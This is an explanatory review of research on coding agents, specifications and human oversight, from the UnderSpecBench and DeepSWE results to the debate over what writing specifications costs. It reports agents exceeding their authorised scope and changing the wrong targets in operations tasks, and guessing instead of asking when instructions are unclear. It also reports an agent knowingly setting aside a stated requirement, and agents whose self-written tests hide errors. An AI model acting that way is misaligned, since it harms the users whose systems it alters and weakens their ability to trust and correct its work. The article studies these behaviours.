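A wrong guess in a code repair usually fails a test, but in operations work, where agents delete files, restart services and change live settings, it can destroy something. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built a benchmark called UnderSpecBench from 69 such tasks, each based on a documented incident, vulnerability or tool behaviour. For each task, they kept the environment and the correct action fixed and wrote 32 versions of the instruction, varying how clearly it stated the intended action (four levels), how exactly it named the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems (two levels).

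The experiment covered five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4, with no human approving individual commands. The agents acted in roughly half to four fifths of runs. In 56% to 68% of those runs, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required, which amounts to 27% to 46% of all runs.

How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it identified the target uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes, meaning the agent did the task correctly and nothing extra. When the instruction used a phrase like "the old one", which could fit several objects, 8.6% were safe successes, and in 75.1% the agent changed the wrong thing. Unclear intent mattered less, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would reach shared systems (64.0%)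 as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

Even when an exact name identified a unique target, the agents still overstepped the authorised scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. DeepSeek-V4 completed the most tasks safely but also overstepped most often, because it acted in 83% of runs and asked a question in only 1.7%.

The harness also has some influence. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own Codex and in 10.5% inside the open-source agent OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex makes asking a more obvious option, but they did not test this directly.

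### Requirements that an agent reads and sets aside

Complete instructions help only if the agent follows them. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes cases where an agent considers a design that meets a stated requirement, then chooses one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The paper calls this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on a good enough option.

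In one example, a Python library converts raw data into structured objects, and some fields fail to convert. The task asks for a function that repairs the failed fields with new data while preserving the fields that worked. DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which is correct. It then chose to merge all the new data, because that kept some error messages the task didn't mention. In its reasoning, it called the result "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The program failed two of 69 tests, so the whole task counted as a failure.

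Asking an agent to check its work seldom uncovers such a choice, because the agent has already accepted it. Just before the agent starts to write code, Wang and Zhang send it a message that appears to come from the project's maintainers. The message tells the agent that the maintainers may revise the task description and asks it, as their adviser, where it concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, what it chose and why. In the next message, Wang and Zhang tell the agent that the maintainers did not send the first one and that the task is unchanged. The agent must then list the alternatives to each choice it reported, check them against the description and finish the job.

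On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, this raised the solve rates of three models by an average of 5.09 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper relative of Sol, went from 44.3% to 50.2%. On the 51 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Pro, five models gained an average of 7.06 points. Each of those tasks is worth about two points, so the individual gains equal two to six tasks. No single result is strong evidence, but all the models improved.

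Most of the improvement seems to have come from the advisory role. When Wang and Zhang asked Luna the question without that role, it solved 43.4% of the DeepSWE tasks, the same as with no intervention in the matching run. With an ordinary request to review its plan for mistakes, it solved 44.2%.

Luna reported choices of this kind in 61 of the 113 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105, although these counts include choices the agent was still undecided about. Luna most often reinterpreted the requirement, while DeepSeek most often assumed that some cases covered by the requirement would never arise. Luna still failed half the tasks after the intervention, so satisficing probably accounts for only a modest part of its failures.

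### Many instructions at once

There is also a limit to how much an agent can handle in one run. Lieret and colleagues measured it by giving an agent the same 684 bugs under two conditions. In one, the agent got the whole list of bugs for a codebase, 34 on average, to work through in a single run. In the other, it got a fresh run for each bug, with the same information about that bug.

With only line ranges, separate runs raised Sol's success rate from 19.2% to 39.2% and Luna's from 10.7% to 31.3%. When the agents also had the issue reports, separate runs helped Sol only slightly but raised Luna's rate from 43.8% to 82.9%. Luna could therefore fix most of these bugs, but it failed on about half of those when it received them together.

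The grading may exaggerate this. A bug counts as fixed only if the project's original tests still pass, so one careless edit in a shared run could make every bug in that codebase count as unfixed. The experiment also lengthens the instructions and the work together, so it can't separate their effects. Either way, it makes sense to split a long list, as the LessWrong commenter did by giving each item to its own subagent.

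There is less evidence that a long description of a single task does harm. Khatib and colleagues found that long bug reports were associated with failure, but those reports may describe harder bugs. GPT-5.5's decline at level 5 of *SWE-CHAIN* is small enough to be noise.

### The shape of the curve

No experiment has tested a wide range of models at every level of specification on the same tasks, so the overall pattern has to be inferred from partial evidence. Success seems to rise slowly while added detail only helps the agent find where to look, then steeply once the specification covers the expected behaviour and what must stay the same, and then to level off.

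The clearest evidence on model strength comes from *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which took one real bug from each of 200 web applications. When given one sentence asking them to find and fix faults in a single part of the application, such as board sharing in the project board tool Focalboard, five agents fixed between 35.0% and 51.5% of the bugs. With a detailed description of the bug and the expected behaviour, all five fixed between 96.0% and 96.5%. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 16.5 points to half a point.

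Most failures with the short request happened because the agent didn't find the bug's cause, according to records of the agents' work. Averaged over 14 agents, 75.4% of runs reached the right feature, 50.0% identified the faulty behaviour, 43.8% found its cause and 41.0% fixed it. Once an agent knew the cause, it nearly always succeeded. In Focalboard, for example, a bug kept a shared board out of the recipient's sidebar. Claude Opus 5 saw the empty sidebar but concluded that it was intended, because the existing tests expected it. It could have fixed the bug with one function call if anyone had told it that the board should be there.

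Yao and colleagues chose bugs that are hard to find but obvious once seen, which partly explains the 96%. When the implementation itself is hard, success levels off at a much lower rate as the specification gets more detailed, and strong models keep their lead. In *SWE-CHAIN*, for instance, Opus 4.7 resolved three times as many new tests as MiniMax M2.7 at the same level of detail. On DeepSWE, the models that Wang and Zhang tested failed about half the tasks despite having full descriptions.

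Stronger models also seem to need less help finding the relevant files. In the experiments of Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of issues when it asked for and received file locations, and 37.9% when it did not. For its successor, Sonnet 4, the figures were 67.2% and 60.8%. The models chose when to ask, so the issues in the two groups may differ, but the pattern is consistent with the results on bug reports, where two fairly small models did much worse without file names.

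Stronger models have made less progress in working without a statement of what the user wants. Sol fixed fewer than one bug in twenty without such a statement, and the best of the 15 agents in SWEeper-Bench, Grok 4.6, still missed 41% of the bugs. Adding hints to a benchmark's tasks changes how well models do, so the same two models can look far apart or equal depending on how much information the task descriptions give.

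## Who decides what when people work with coding agents?

Agents do far better once someone has stated the behaviour they should produce. In everyday use, a person can state it before the agent starts or correct the agent along the way. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The sessions came from about 235,000 people and took place between October 2025 and April 2026.

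### Counting the decisions

Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than any researcher, read the transcripts and attributed each decision it listed to the user or to Claude. This gave the user's share of the planning decisions and of the execution decisions in each session.

Suppose a session on the rate limiter has five planning decisions and ten execution decisions. The user decides to limit by account, sets the cap at 100 requests a minute and asks for each refusal to include a waiting time. Claude picks the token bucket and decides what counts as done, so the user's planning share is 60%. If the user also names one file and Claude makes the other nine choices about the code, the user's execution share is 10%.

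A typical session had about four turns. Claude took around ten actions per user prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. In sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per prompt, compared with about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

The 70% figure probably overstates the user's role somewhat, because the count ignores how much each decision mattered and how long it took. Typing "yes" to a design that Claude proposed counts the same as working out the design, though it is a much smaller decision. The classifier can also list only decisions that show in the transcript, so it may miss a planning decision that Claude made without mentioning it.

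Anthropic's sample left out "headless" use, in which a script or a person gives Claude a single prompt and nobody steers it afterwards. People presumably decide less in such sessions, and Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. The sample also left out sessions inside other companies' code editors, where programmers may stay closer to the code, so the exclusions could push the average either way.

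Anthropic makes the tool, and one Claude model judged how much another had decided. The company checked its classifiers against automatic records and a strong reference model, which agreed with them on most sessions. It could not use human labels as the standard because many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably.

### What the more expert users did differently

The same study rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A senior engineer asking their first question about Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

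A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap comes from differences in the work. When Anthropic adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale added 9% to the actions and 13% to the output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output, compared with 140% and more than 400% before the adjustment.

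Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if a classifier judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, and sessions rated intermediate or higher 28% to 33%. These rates are low mainly because many sessions leave no hard evidence. Novice sessions achieved at least partial success 77% of the time, and the higher-rated sessions 91% to 92%. Most of the gain therefore came from a working grasp of the subject, and deep mastery added little.

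Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Experts tended to get stuck on harder problems, so this comparison may understate how much their knowledge helped.

These results are partly circular. The classifier rated expertise by how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether users corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Because precise instructions counted toward expertise, the link between expertise and success is partly a link between good specification and success. Telling Claude to run the tests also raises a user's expertise rating and, if the tests pass, produces the evidence that makes the success "verified".

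The experiments that changed only the task description are therefore better evidence that detail helps. Anthropic's data also indicate that the detail need not come from a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than the software group, although this may only be because managers are more likely to write that they got what they wanted. Nobody checked whether people went on to use the code.

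### Keeping hold of the plan

Transcripts don't show the thinking people do away from the keyboard, but several research groups have studied it by watching and interviewing developers. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. Of the 11 observed developers who were building new features, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it.

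The developers' control over the code depended on how well they knew the field. Nine developers, all working in fields they knew, reviewed every change the agent made. Three who were working outside their field let the agent lead the implementation and judged the result by how the program behaved, though they still stopped the agent from installing software they didn't want. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain an unfamiliar codebase.

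The survey respondents said they had to change the agent's code about half the time. Huang and colleagues recruited them from people active on AI projects on GitHub, so they were probably keener on agents than most developers. Their answers also predate the improvement in agents in the winter of 2025–26. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that developers accepted 74.1% of agents' contributions without modification. The two figures are compatible, since a developer may correct an agent several times before anyone submits a pull request.

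*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four ways developers oversee an agent: configuring it before the first prompt, planning with it, monitoring it as it runs and reviewing the result. The study is based on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Because the agent's code was hard to review, some developers took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This puts responsibility for correctness back on whoever decided what the tests should check.

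*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) divides the process more finely, into seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update the reusable instructions and other assets for later tasks. The researchers based these stages on watching 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then having each draw a diagram of how they supervised. The stages form loops, so a vague plan can lead to extra monitoring and correction later.

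Park and colleagues applied the framework to Reddit discussions and found that developers managed the load by concentrating their effort in planning, giving some of the supervision to other agents, and turning guidance they kept repeating into reusable assets. The finding about planning rests on what people post online about their methods. The observed sessions could hardly have tested it, because participants had to bring a task with a clearly defined goal that fitted into 40 minutes, and so had made many of the planning decisions before the recording began.

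### Why developers keep some tasks

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 when they chose to work without one. Respondents could pick several reasons. The most common, chosen by 59%, was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier. To understand the problem deeply or practise a skill was a reason for 51%, and 38% said that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself.

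Respondents also rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Planning had the smallest share of respondents giving a 4 or 5, at 34%, and testing had the largest, at 53%. This fits the division of labour in Anthropic's transcripts, but the difference is modest. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while the kind of work explained 2.1%. Some people let the agent plan alone and others watch it write tests, so "people plan and agents execute" is true on average but not for many individuals.

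Developers usually stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. When instructions were ambiguous, 57% wanted the agent to stop and check, but agents in the experiments on missing information often failed to do so.

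### Supervision and rubber-stamping

A developer who approves an agent's action has formally decided to allow it, but may have given it little thought. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. This was almost as common among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the others (67%), and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to scrutinise the agents' requests less.

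Although 83% of respondents said that agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) gave 24 developers tasks in an unfamiliar codebase and compared Copilot's agent with a version that only answers questions. With the agent, developers finished sooner and reported less workload, but they went from actively collaborating to passively supervising, and their code was not significantly more correct.

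The survey has weaknesses. Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample, and they kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mostly because they discarded those completed implausibly fast. Developers can also misjudge their own habits. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares two years of activity logs from 800 professional developers with a survey of 62. The AI users said they were more productive and little else had changed, but their logs showed that they wrote and edited more and switched contexts increasingly often.

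### What changed in the repositories

Project histories avoid that problem, because they record what developers did. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after coding agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without visible agent activity. Pull-request descriptions, the text that accompanies a proposed code change, changed the most, growing by 76.8%. Developers also tested slightly more, and their coding effort stayed stable.

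The longer descriptions do not prove that work has moved from coding into specification, because a pull-request description usually explains a finished change to reviewers, whereas a specification sets out what an agent should build. Agents can also write long descriptions, so the extra text may have taken developers little effort. Stable coding effort is more informative, because it counts against the idea that developers in these projects simply stopped coding when agents appeared. However, a measure taken from repositories does not capture how much thinking went into each change.

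Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived, but the same happened in the comparison group. Awan concludes that a wider trend was responsible. But some developers in the comparison group may have used agents privately, which would hide part of the agents' effect.

Other evidence suggests that the move towards checking has been gradual. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time and found that their work shifted only modestly towards verification.

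### How much code the labs' own models write

Agents now write a very large share of the code at the leading labs. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a November filing for its stock-market listing, states that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Europa Press quoted the statement in Spanish in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). A company can face legal claims over false statements in such a filing, so the figure is probably accurate by Anthropic's own definition.

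That definition matters when comparing the figure with others. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reported Anthropic's earlier figure. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers Google's figure and a survey by the software company Sonar of 1,149 people who write code or manage developers.

| Source of the figure | Period | AI's share | Share of what |
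|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2026 | over 90% | contributions to the company's code |
| Anthropic | reported June 2026 | over 80% | new production code merged |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | new code, subject to engineers' approval |
| Sonar survey | 2025 | 42% on average | code that AI generated or "significantly assisted" |

Google's figure had been 50% the previous autumn, so the rise is fast even within one company. Comparisons across the rows are unreliable because "significantly assisted" could include a function that a person wrote with heavy use of autocomplete, and the Sonar figure is the respondents' own estimate.

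Anthropic's filing also reports that, in the three months to the end of September 2026, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If the 90% share applied to volume and people wrote the remaining tenth by hand, each engineer would be writing about four and a half times as much code as the average engineer contributed in 2024, which is hard to believe. The share may count contributions of very different sizes, or the remaining tenth may include code that other programs generated. Either way, a 90% share does not mean that engineers write a tenth of what they used to.

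The share also doesn't show who chose the changes, how many drafts an engineer rejected, or how much of the new code anyone needed. According to Europa Press, people still direct the development of Anthropic's models. Progress there has also sped up far less than the volume of code. The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had access to internal evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. AI development also depends on computing power and on choosing the right experiments, which 45 times as much code does not provide.

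## Does writing a precise specification cost less than writing the code?

People still make most of the planning decisions, so an agent saves them time only if they can write those decisions down faster than they could write the code. Gabriella Gonzalez doubts that they can, and explains why in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on Haskell for all, her blog about the programming language Haskell.

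### The argument and its example

Gonzalez's example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that assigns tickets from a project tracker to coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for Symphony and invited readers to have an agent build the program from it in any programming language. Gonzalez objects that much of the specification is pseudocode. It lists the fields of each data record with their types and gives the start-up routine as a function. The rule for retrying after a failure is a formula, `min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), cap)` milliseconds, so the program waits 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to a default cap of five minutes. One section repeats earlier settings so that an agent can implement them quickly.

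Even this was not enough detail for Claude Code to build a working version of Symphony. When Gonzalez asked it for one in Haskell, the result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the program ran without error messages but made no progress on a sample ticket to create an empty repository. OpenAI could add more detail, but the specification is already a sixth as long as Symphony's code.

Gonzalez concludes that a document precise enough to reliably produce a working program must closely resemble code, so a team in a hurry would do better to write the code directly. Gonzalez also doubts that specifications make people think harder, because a company that adopts them to save time won't leave time for the thinking.

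The Haskell build was a single attempt in a fairly uncommon language. Gonzalez replies that an agent that struggles with Haskell has not learned to generalise, which may be true but matters little to somebody who wants the program in Python. The document's length is also a problem for the argument, because even with all that pseudocode it leaves five sixths of the text to the agent.

### Dijkstra on interfaces and Brooks on essential difficulty

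Gonzalez relies on an essay, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), in which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra opposed the idea of machines that people could instruct in their native languages. Dijkstra pointed out that an interface divides labour but also adds to it, because both sides have to communicate across it, so changing the interface can increase the work on both. Formal notation keeps the interface narrow. A formal text has to follow only a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense that are easy to write in English.

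Dijkstra suspected in an essay that machines programmed in ordinary language would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". Developers have since made them, but how hard they are to use is still an open question. *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, a blog post about the essay, divides the work an interface requires into stating the intent, translating it, verifying the result and resolving ambiguities. Agents now do the translation, but people still do much of the rest.

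*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulty of software into an essential part and an accidental part. The essential part is working out the concepts that make up the program, such as its data, its algorithms and how they fit together. The accidental part is expressing those concepts in a programming language and fitting them to the machine. If accidental work takes a share *a* of the total time, eliminating it makes the job 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. The job becomes twice as fast if the share is one half, and ten times as fast if it is nine tenths. Brooks believed conceptual work already took most of the time.

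Brooks also considered generating programs from specifications, which people had been anticipating for almost 40 years. He thought it worked only in fields such as sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem and programmers have explicit rules for choosing a method, and he could hardly imagine how it would extend to ordinary software. Agents can now generate ordinary software from specifications, but the arithmetic still holds.

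Brooks sets an upper limit on the saving, which could still be large, while Gonzalez expects little or no saving. That limit rises if agents do some of the essential work, and Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions in the sessions that Anthropic studied.

Brooks thought clients could not completely specify a modern product until they had built and tried some versions of it. He proposed rapid prototyping as the remedy, and agents make prototypes far cheaper. A client who can try three versions in an afternoon may never need a precise specification in advance.

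### Shared conventions

The newsletter post *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* uses a definition in which a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs and code is one member of that set. If a business person asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres, the set includes phone apps and command-line scripts. Asking for a text box on a website shrinks the set but still leaves open whether a mile is 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres. The specification is sufficient once the person would be satisfied with any reasonable program in the set, which can happen while the set is still very large.

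This refutes the slogan that a sufficient specification has to be code. But Gonzalez's practical point could still hold if people usually care about nearly every detail, or if agents tend to write programs that meet the specification but aren't what people want.

Conventions make that less likely. CodeSpeak (2026), which makes a tool that generates code from short specifications, argues that much application code consists of tedious details that are obvious to people and now to language models. For its *Real-World Case Studies*, the company generated specifications from parts of open-source projects, then regenerated the code from them. The 255 lines of code in the subtitle module of yt-dlp, a video downloader, became a 38-line specification. All but one of the project's tests passed before and after the change.

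These are a vendor's own figures for small modules, and the models may have seen the original code in training. The specifications also came from finished programs, so somebody had already made the design decisions. Deciding how to treat a malformed subtitle file takes as long whether writing it down takes one line or ten. A short specification saves only the typing and debugging, which Brooks called accidental.

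Conventions can also mislead, as the obvious formula for the waiting time did in five of the six classroom rate limiters.

### Questions and tests

A person does not have to write down everything at the start. Brooker (2025), in *On the success of 'natural language programming'*, answers Dijkstra by pointing out that people have always specified almost all programs in natural language. Teams cope with the ambiguity by using context and asking questions. For example, when a customer wants a "daily average", a programmer asks whether that means the mean or the median. Brooker thinks a specification develops through repeated exchanges with an agent, and that it is a mistake to count each exchange as a failure. Once the person and the agent have agreed on what a term means, later requests can rely on that meaning.

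Brooker works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services, whose parent company sells a specification tool, but the description of ordinary practice is fair. Brooker also accepts that prose is sometimes not enough. For example, an ambiguity in the published description of Paxos, a method that lets several computers agree on a value, directly caused a common bug in its implementations. Brooker expects programmers to return to formal notation for such cases.

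Clarifying a specification through conversation works only if someone notices the ambiguity. Agents often guess instead of asking, and if the resulting program looks plausible, the user has no reason to clarify further. This moves some of the work from writing the specification to checking the program, where it is harder to see.

In *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Clear Specs*, Eisele suggests that before any coding begins, one agent should draft a specification with its assumptions, edge cases and open questions, a second agent should look for flaws in it, and a person should approve the result. Approval takes time because a specification can contradict itself, omit what happens when an outside service refuses a request, or fail to say what its author meant.

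Tests save the most time when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A few lines of code can test any sorting program by confirming that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Sometimes the tests already exist. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes how up to 64 Claude agents translated Bun, a JavaScript runtime with 535,496 lines of code, from Zig into Rust in 11 days. The agents checked their work against an existing suite of a million assertions. Developers of a new feature would have to write the tests first.

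Gonzalez's counterexample is YAML, a widely used format for configuration files. It has an extremely detailed specification and a conformance test suite, yet the vast majority of its implementations don't fully conform. This is weak evidence about agents, because people probably wrote most of those implementations and may have stopped once their own users were satisfied. But it suggests that full conformance can still take a lot of work, even with good tests.

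### Many programs from one specification

The work of writing a specification matters less if several programs are built from it. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's Codex built Symphony in TypeScript, Python and Rust from the same document, but gives no test results. Gonzalez's failure in Haskell is evidence against such reuse, though the conditions may have differed. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) write in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* that their team at OpenAI had invested heavily in automated tests and guardrails for Codex, which someone starting from the document alone would not have.

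Most programs are written only once. After that, a specification is useful again only if it helps with later changes, which requires somebody to keep it accurate.

### A simple model of the cost

A formula shows how these considerations trade off. Let S be the hours a person spends on the specification and V the hours needed to check one attempt. D is the time it takes to diagnose a failed attempt and amend the specification, and p is the chance that the person accepts an attempt. If each attempt has the same chance, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, and (1 − p)/p of them fail. The expected human time is then:

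S + V/p + D(1 − p)/p

Suppose the task takes ten hours to code by hand, and V and D are one hour each. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Specification | S | p | Checking, V/p | Diagnosis, D(1 − p)/p | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief request | 0.5 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| Expected behaviour and constraints | 2 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Nearly every detail | 6 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 7.1 |

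The brief request saves almost nothing, because the person checks five attempts and diagnoses four failures. Spending another hour and a half on the specification saves seven and a half hours of checking and diagnosing. Four more hours spent adding detail save only about 24 minutes, because few failures remain to prevent and somebody has to check the program at least once anyway.

The best amount of detail therefore lies between the extremes as long as p rises steeply at first and then levels off. It did roughly that in the experiments that varied the description and kept the task fixed. In these terms, Gonzalez believes that p stays low until S is close to ten hours. That is possible for some programs, but one failed build is little evidence of how p changes with S.

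Several things move the best point:

- A better agent moves it towards less detail. If the brief request succeeded 60% of the time, it would take 2.8 hours and beat the two-hour specification.
- Cheap checking does the same. If an existing test suite cut V and D to six minutes each, the brief request would take 1.4 hours in total, even at p = 0.2, and the middle option 2.15.
- Expensive failures favour more detail. With the success rates in the table, the six-hour specification beats the two-hour one only if V and D together exceed about 20 hours, which is plausible for a large system or one where mistakes are dangerous.
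- An agent that drafts the specification lowers S. If nobody reads the draft carefully, p may fall too.

Eisele describes the same U-shaped curve, without data, and places its lowest point around well-structured acceptance criteria. Eisele would write less detailed specifications for exploratory work, where too much detail rules out good ideas, and more detailed ones for chains of agents, because each agent builds on the previous one's misreadings.

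The model's most serious omission is that p measures acceptance, and a person can accept a wrong program. Careless checking lowers V and raises p, so it looks efficient until the defect appears. In a company, V may also be the time of a colleague who already has little to spare for reviews. Attempts are not independent, since an agent may repeat the same wrong guess. Amending the specification should raise p for the next attempt, though. Finally, the ten hours of hand coding include deciding what the program should do, so part of S is work the programmer would have done anyway.

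### How people write specifications for agents

In spec-driven development, developers and agents first write down the intended behaviour, and an agent then builds from that document. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them from 2025 or later. They also looked closely at 266 active, popular repositories, interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed Reddit discussions.

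Two of the most widely used tools, GitHub's Spec Kit and Fission AI's OpenSpec, tell users to keep implementation details out of the specification. But Agarwal and colleagues, who used a language model to judge a sample of 1,000 documents, estimated that 77.6% contained such detail, and that in 58.2% it filled a section or more. Three quarters of the specifications with such detail named classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions.

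This gives Gonzalez some support, since people who want reliable results do drift towards describing the code. But interviewees also gave a narrower reason, saying they added detail where they distrusted the agent or where it had no access to information such as an internal system's error codes or a business rule. The share with implementation sections also varied widely from tool to tool, so templates probably account for some of these sections. The documents are also fairly short, and a typical repository in the sample had 19 of them at 673 words each.

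In nearly all the interviews, the agent drafted the specification, and the person supplied the intent and reviewed the result. Most tool users read the drafts only partially or had other agents review them, and nearly all practitioners checked the code mainly with tests that agents had written. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in all three, and the tests will still pass.

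Practitioners reported that the effort had moved into planning. One told the researchers that "Implementing the actual code is the easiest part right now". A team that had compared specification-driven development with direct prompting wrote on Reddit that the specification-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and that it could not prove any improvement in the code. Most interviewees found agents more reliable with a specification, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in the models over the same months. Many didn't write specifications for bug fixes and small changes, which is sensible if a short request already succeeds most of the time.

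Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from developers working out their goals before they delegate. They propose an experiment in which some developers write a specification and give it to the agent, others write one but don't share it with the agent, and the rest write none. If the second group did as well as the first, the benefit would come from the thinking, and a specification drafted by an agent and read by nobody would be nearly useless.

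Specifications and code also become inconsistent. If a specification says a session expires after 30 minutes and the agent builds 60, the code doesn't follow the specification. If the team later decides on 60 and changes only the code, the specification is out of date. An automatic check can detect either mismatch, but a person has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong. Of the specification files in the sample, 81.5% had only one recorded commit. That figure overstates how many were never updated, because the histories don't follow renamed files and OpenSpec moves each completed change to a new location. Still, many of these files probably record a single change and would be an unreliable basis for a rewrite.

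Some evidence suggests that better specifications go with healthier projects. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, scored the documents of 114 repositories against a rubric based on an international requirements standard. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the top-scoring third and 20.4% in the lowest-scoring third. However, the median number of contributors was 12.5 in the top third and 3 in the bottom third, so the difference may reflect project size and maturity. Results for bug density were mixed.

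### Checking the specification before the code

An agent can also do much of the checking, over many rounds. Joël Abenhaïm, whose company makes a coding agent, used the agent to change its own code, which had 717,725 lines. Closing a panel used to stop the AI's response, and Abenhaïm wanted the response to continue and reappear intact when the user reopened the panel. Much of the code assumed that the panel stayed open, and no existing test covered the new behaviour.

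Abenhaïm described the aim in about a page of prose, and the agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the specification. In each of 14 rounds, a fresh session compared the specification with the existing code and corrected the specification. As the agent discovered dependencies, the number of files it expected to change grew from 110 to 160. The agent then wrote the code in under two and a half hours, and in 17 more rounds fresh sessions compared the code with the finished specification.

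These rounds fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program, about 85 in the specification and 116 in the code. The total includes 25 that Abenhaïm estimated, because a technical problem had erased the lists for five rounds. The whole job took three days and $2,430 in model costs. The new behaviour worked on the first run, and Abenhaïm noticed no bugs in about thirty later sessions.

The specification was far shorter than the code, at 55 pages for a change that added 23,663 lines. But even after 13 rounds of corrections to the specification, the agent did not write the code correctly on the first try. The fifteenth check of the code found ten defects after three checks had found four each, and the next two found none. Two clean checks are therefore modest evidence that no defects remained.

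Abenhaïm also acknowledges that this is one task on private code, reported by the maker of the tool, with no comparison. The agent worked under standing instructions of about 250,000 characters, roughly 40,000 words, which recorded rules learned from earlier failures. Those instructions are part of the specification too, but the work of writing them can't be assigned to any single task. Abenhaïm didn't report how many hours the person spent, so we can't get values for S, V or D from this case.

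Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined the records of nine features in seven of their own projects, five of which were books, research documents or papers rather than software. Claude Code wrote a statement of the decision, a specification, a plan and a task list, then executed the tasks, and the user had to approve each stage. A separate agent checked every document against a fixed list of defects.

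In the four projects with surviving reports, the reviewer reported at least one blocking defect in the first review of 15 of 20 documents, including every specification and every task list. Common faults were technical claims without evidence, subjective acceptance criteria and verification steps that could not run. Nobody confirmed how many of the reported defects were real. The reviewer reported defects in 106 of 111 reviews, although its instructions described finding none as the usual outcome, so some of its complaints may have been unnecessary.

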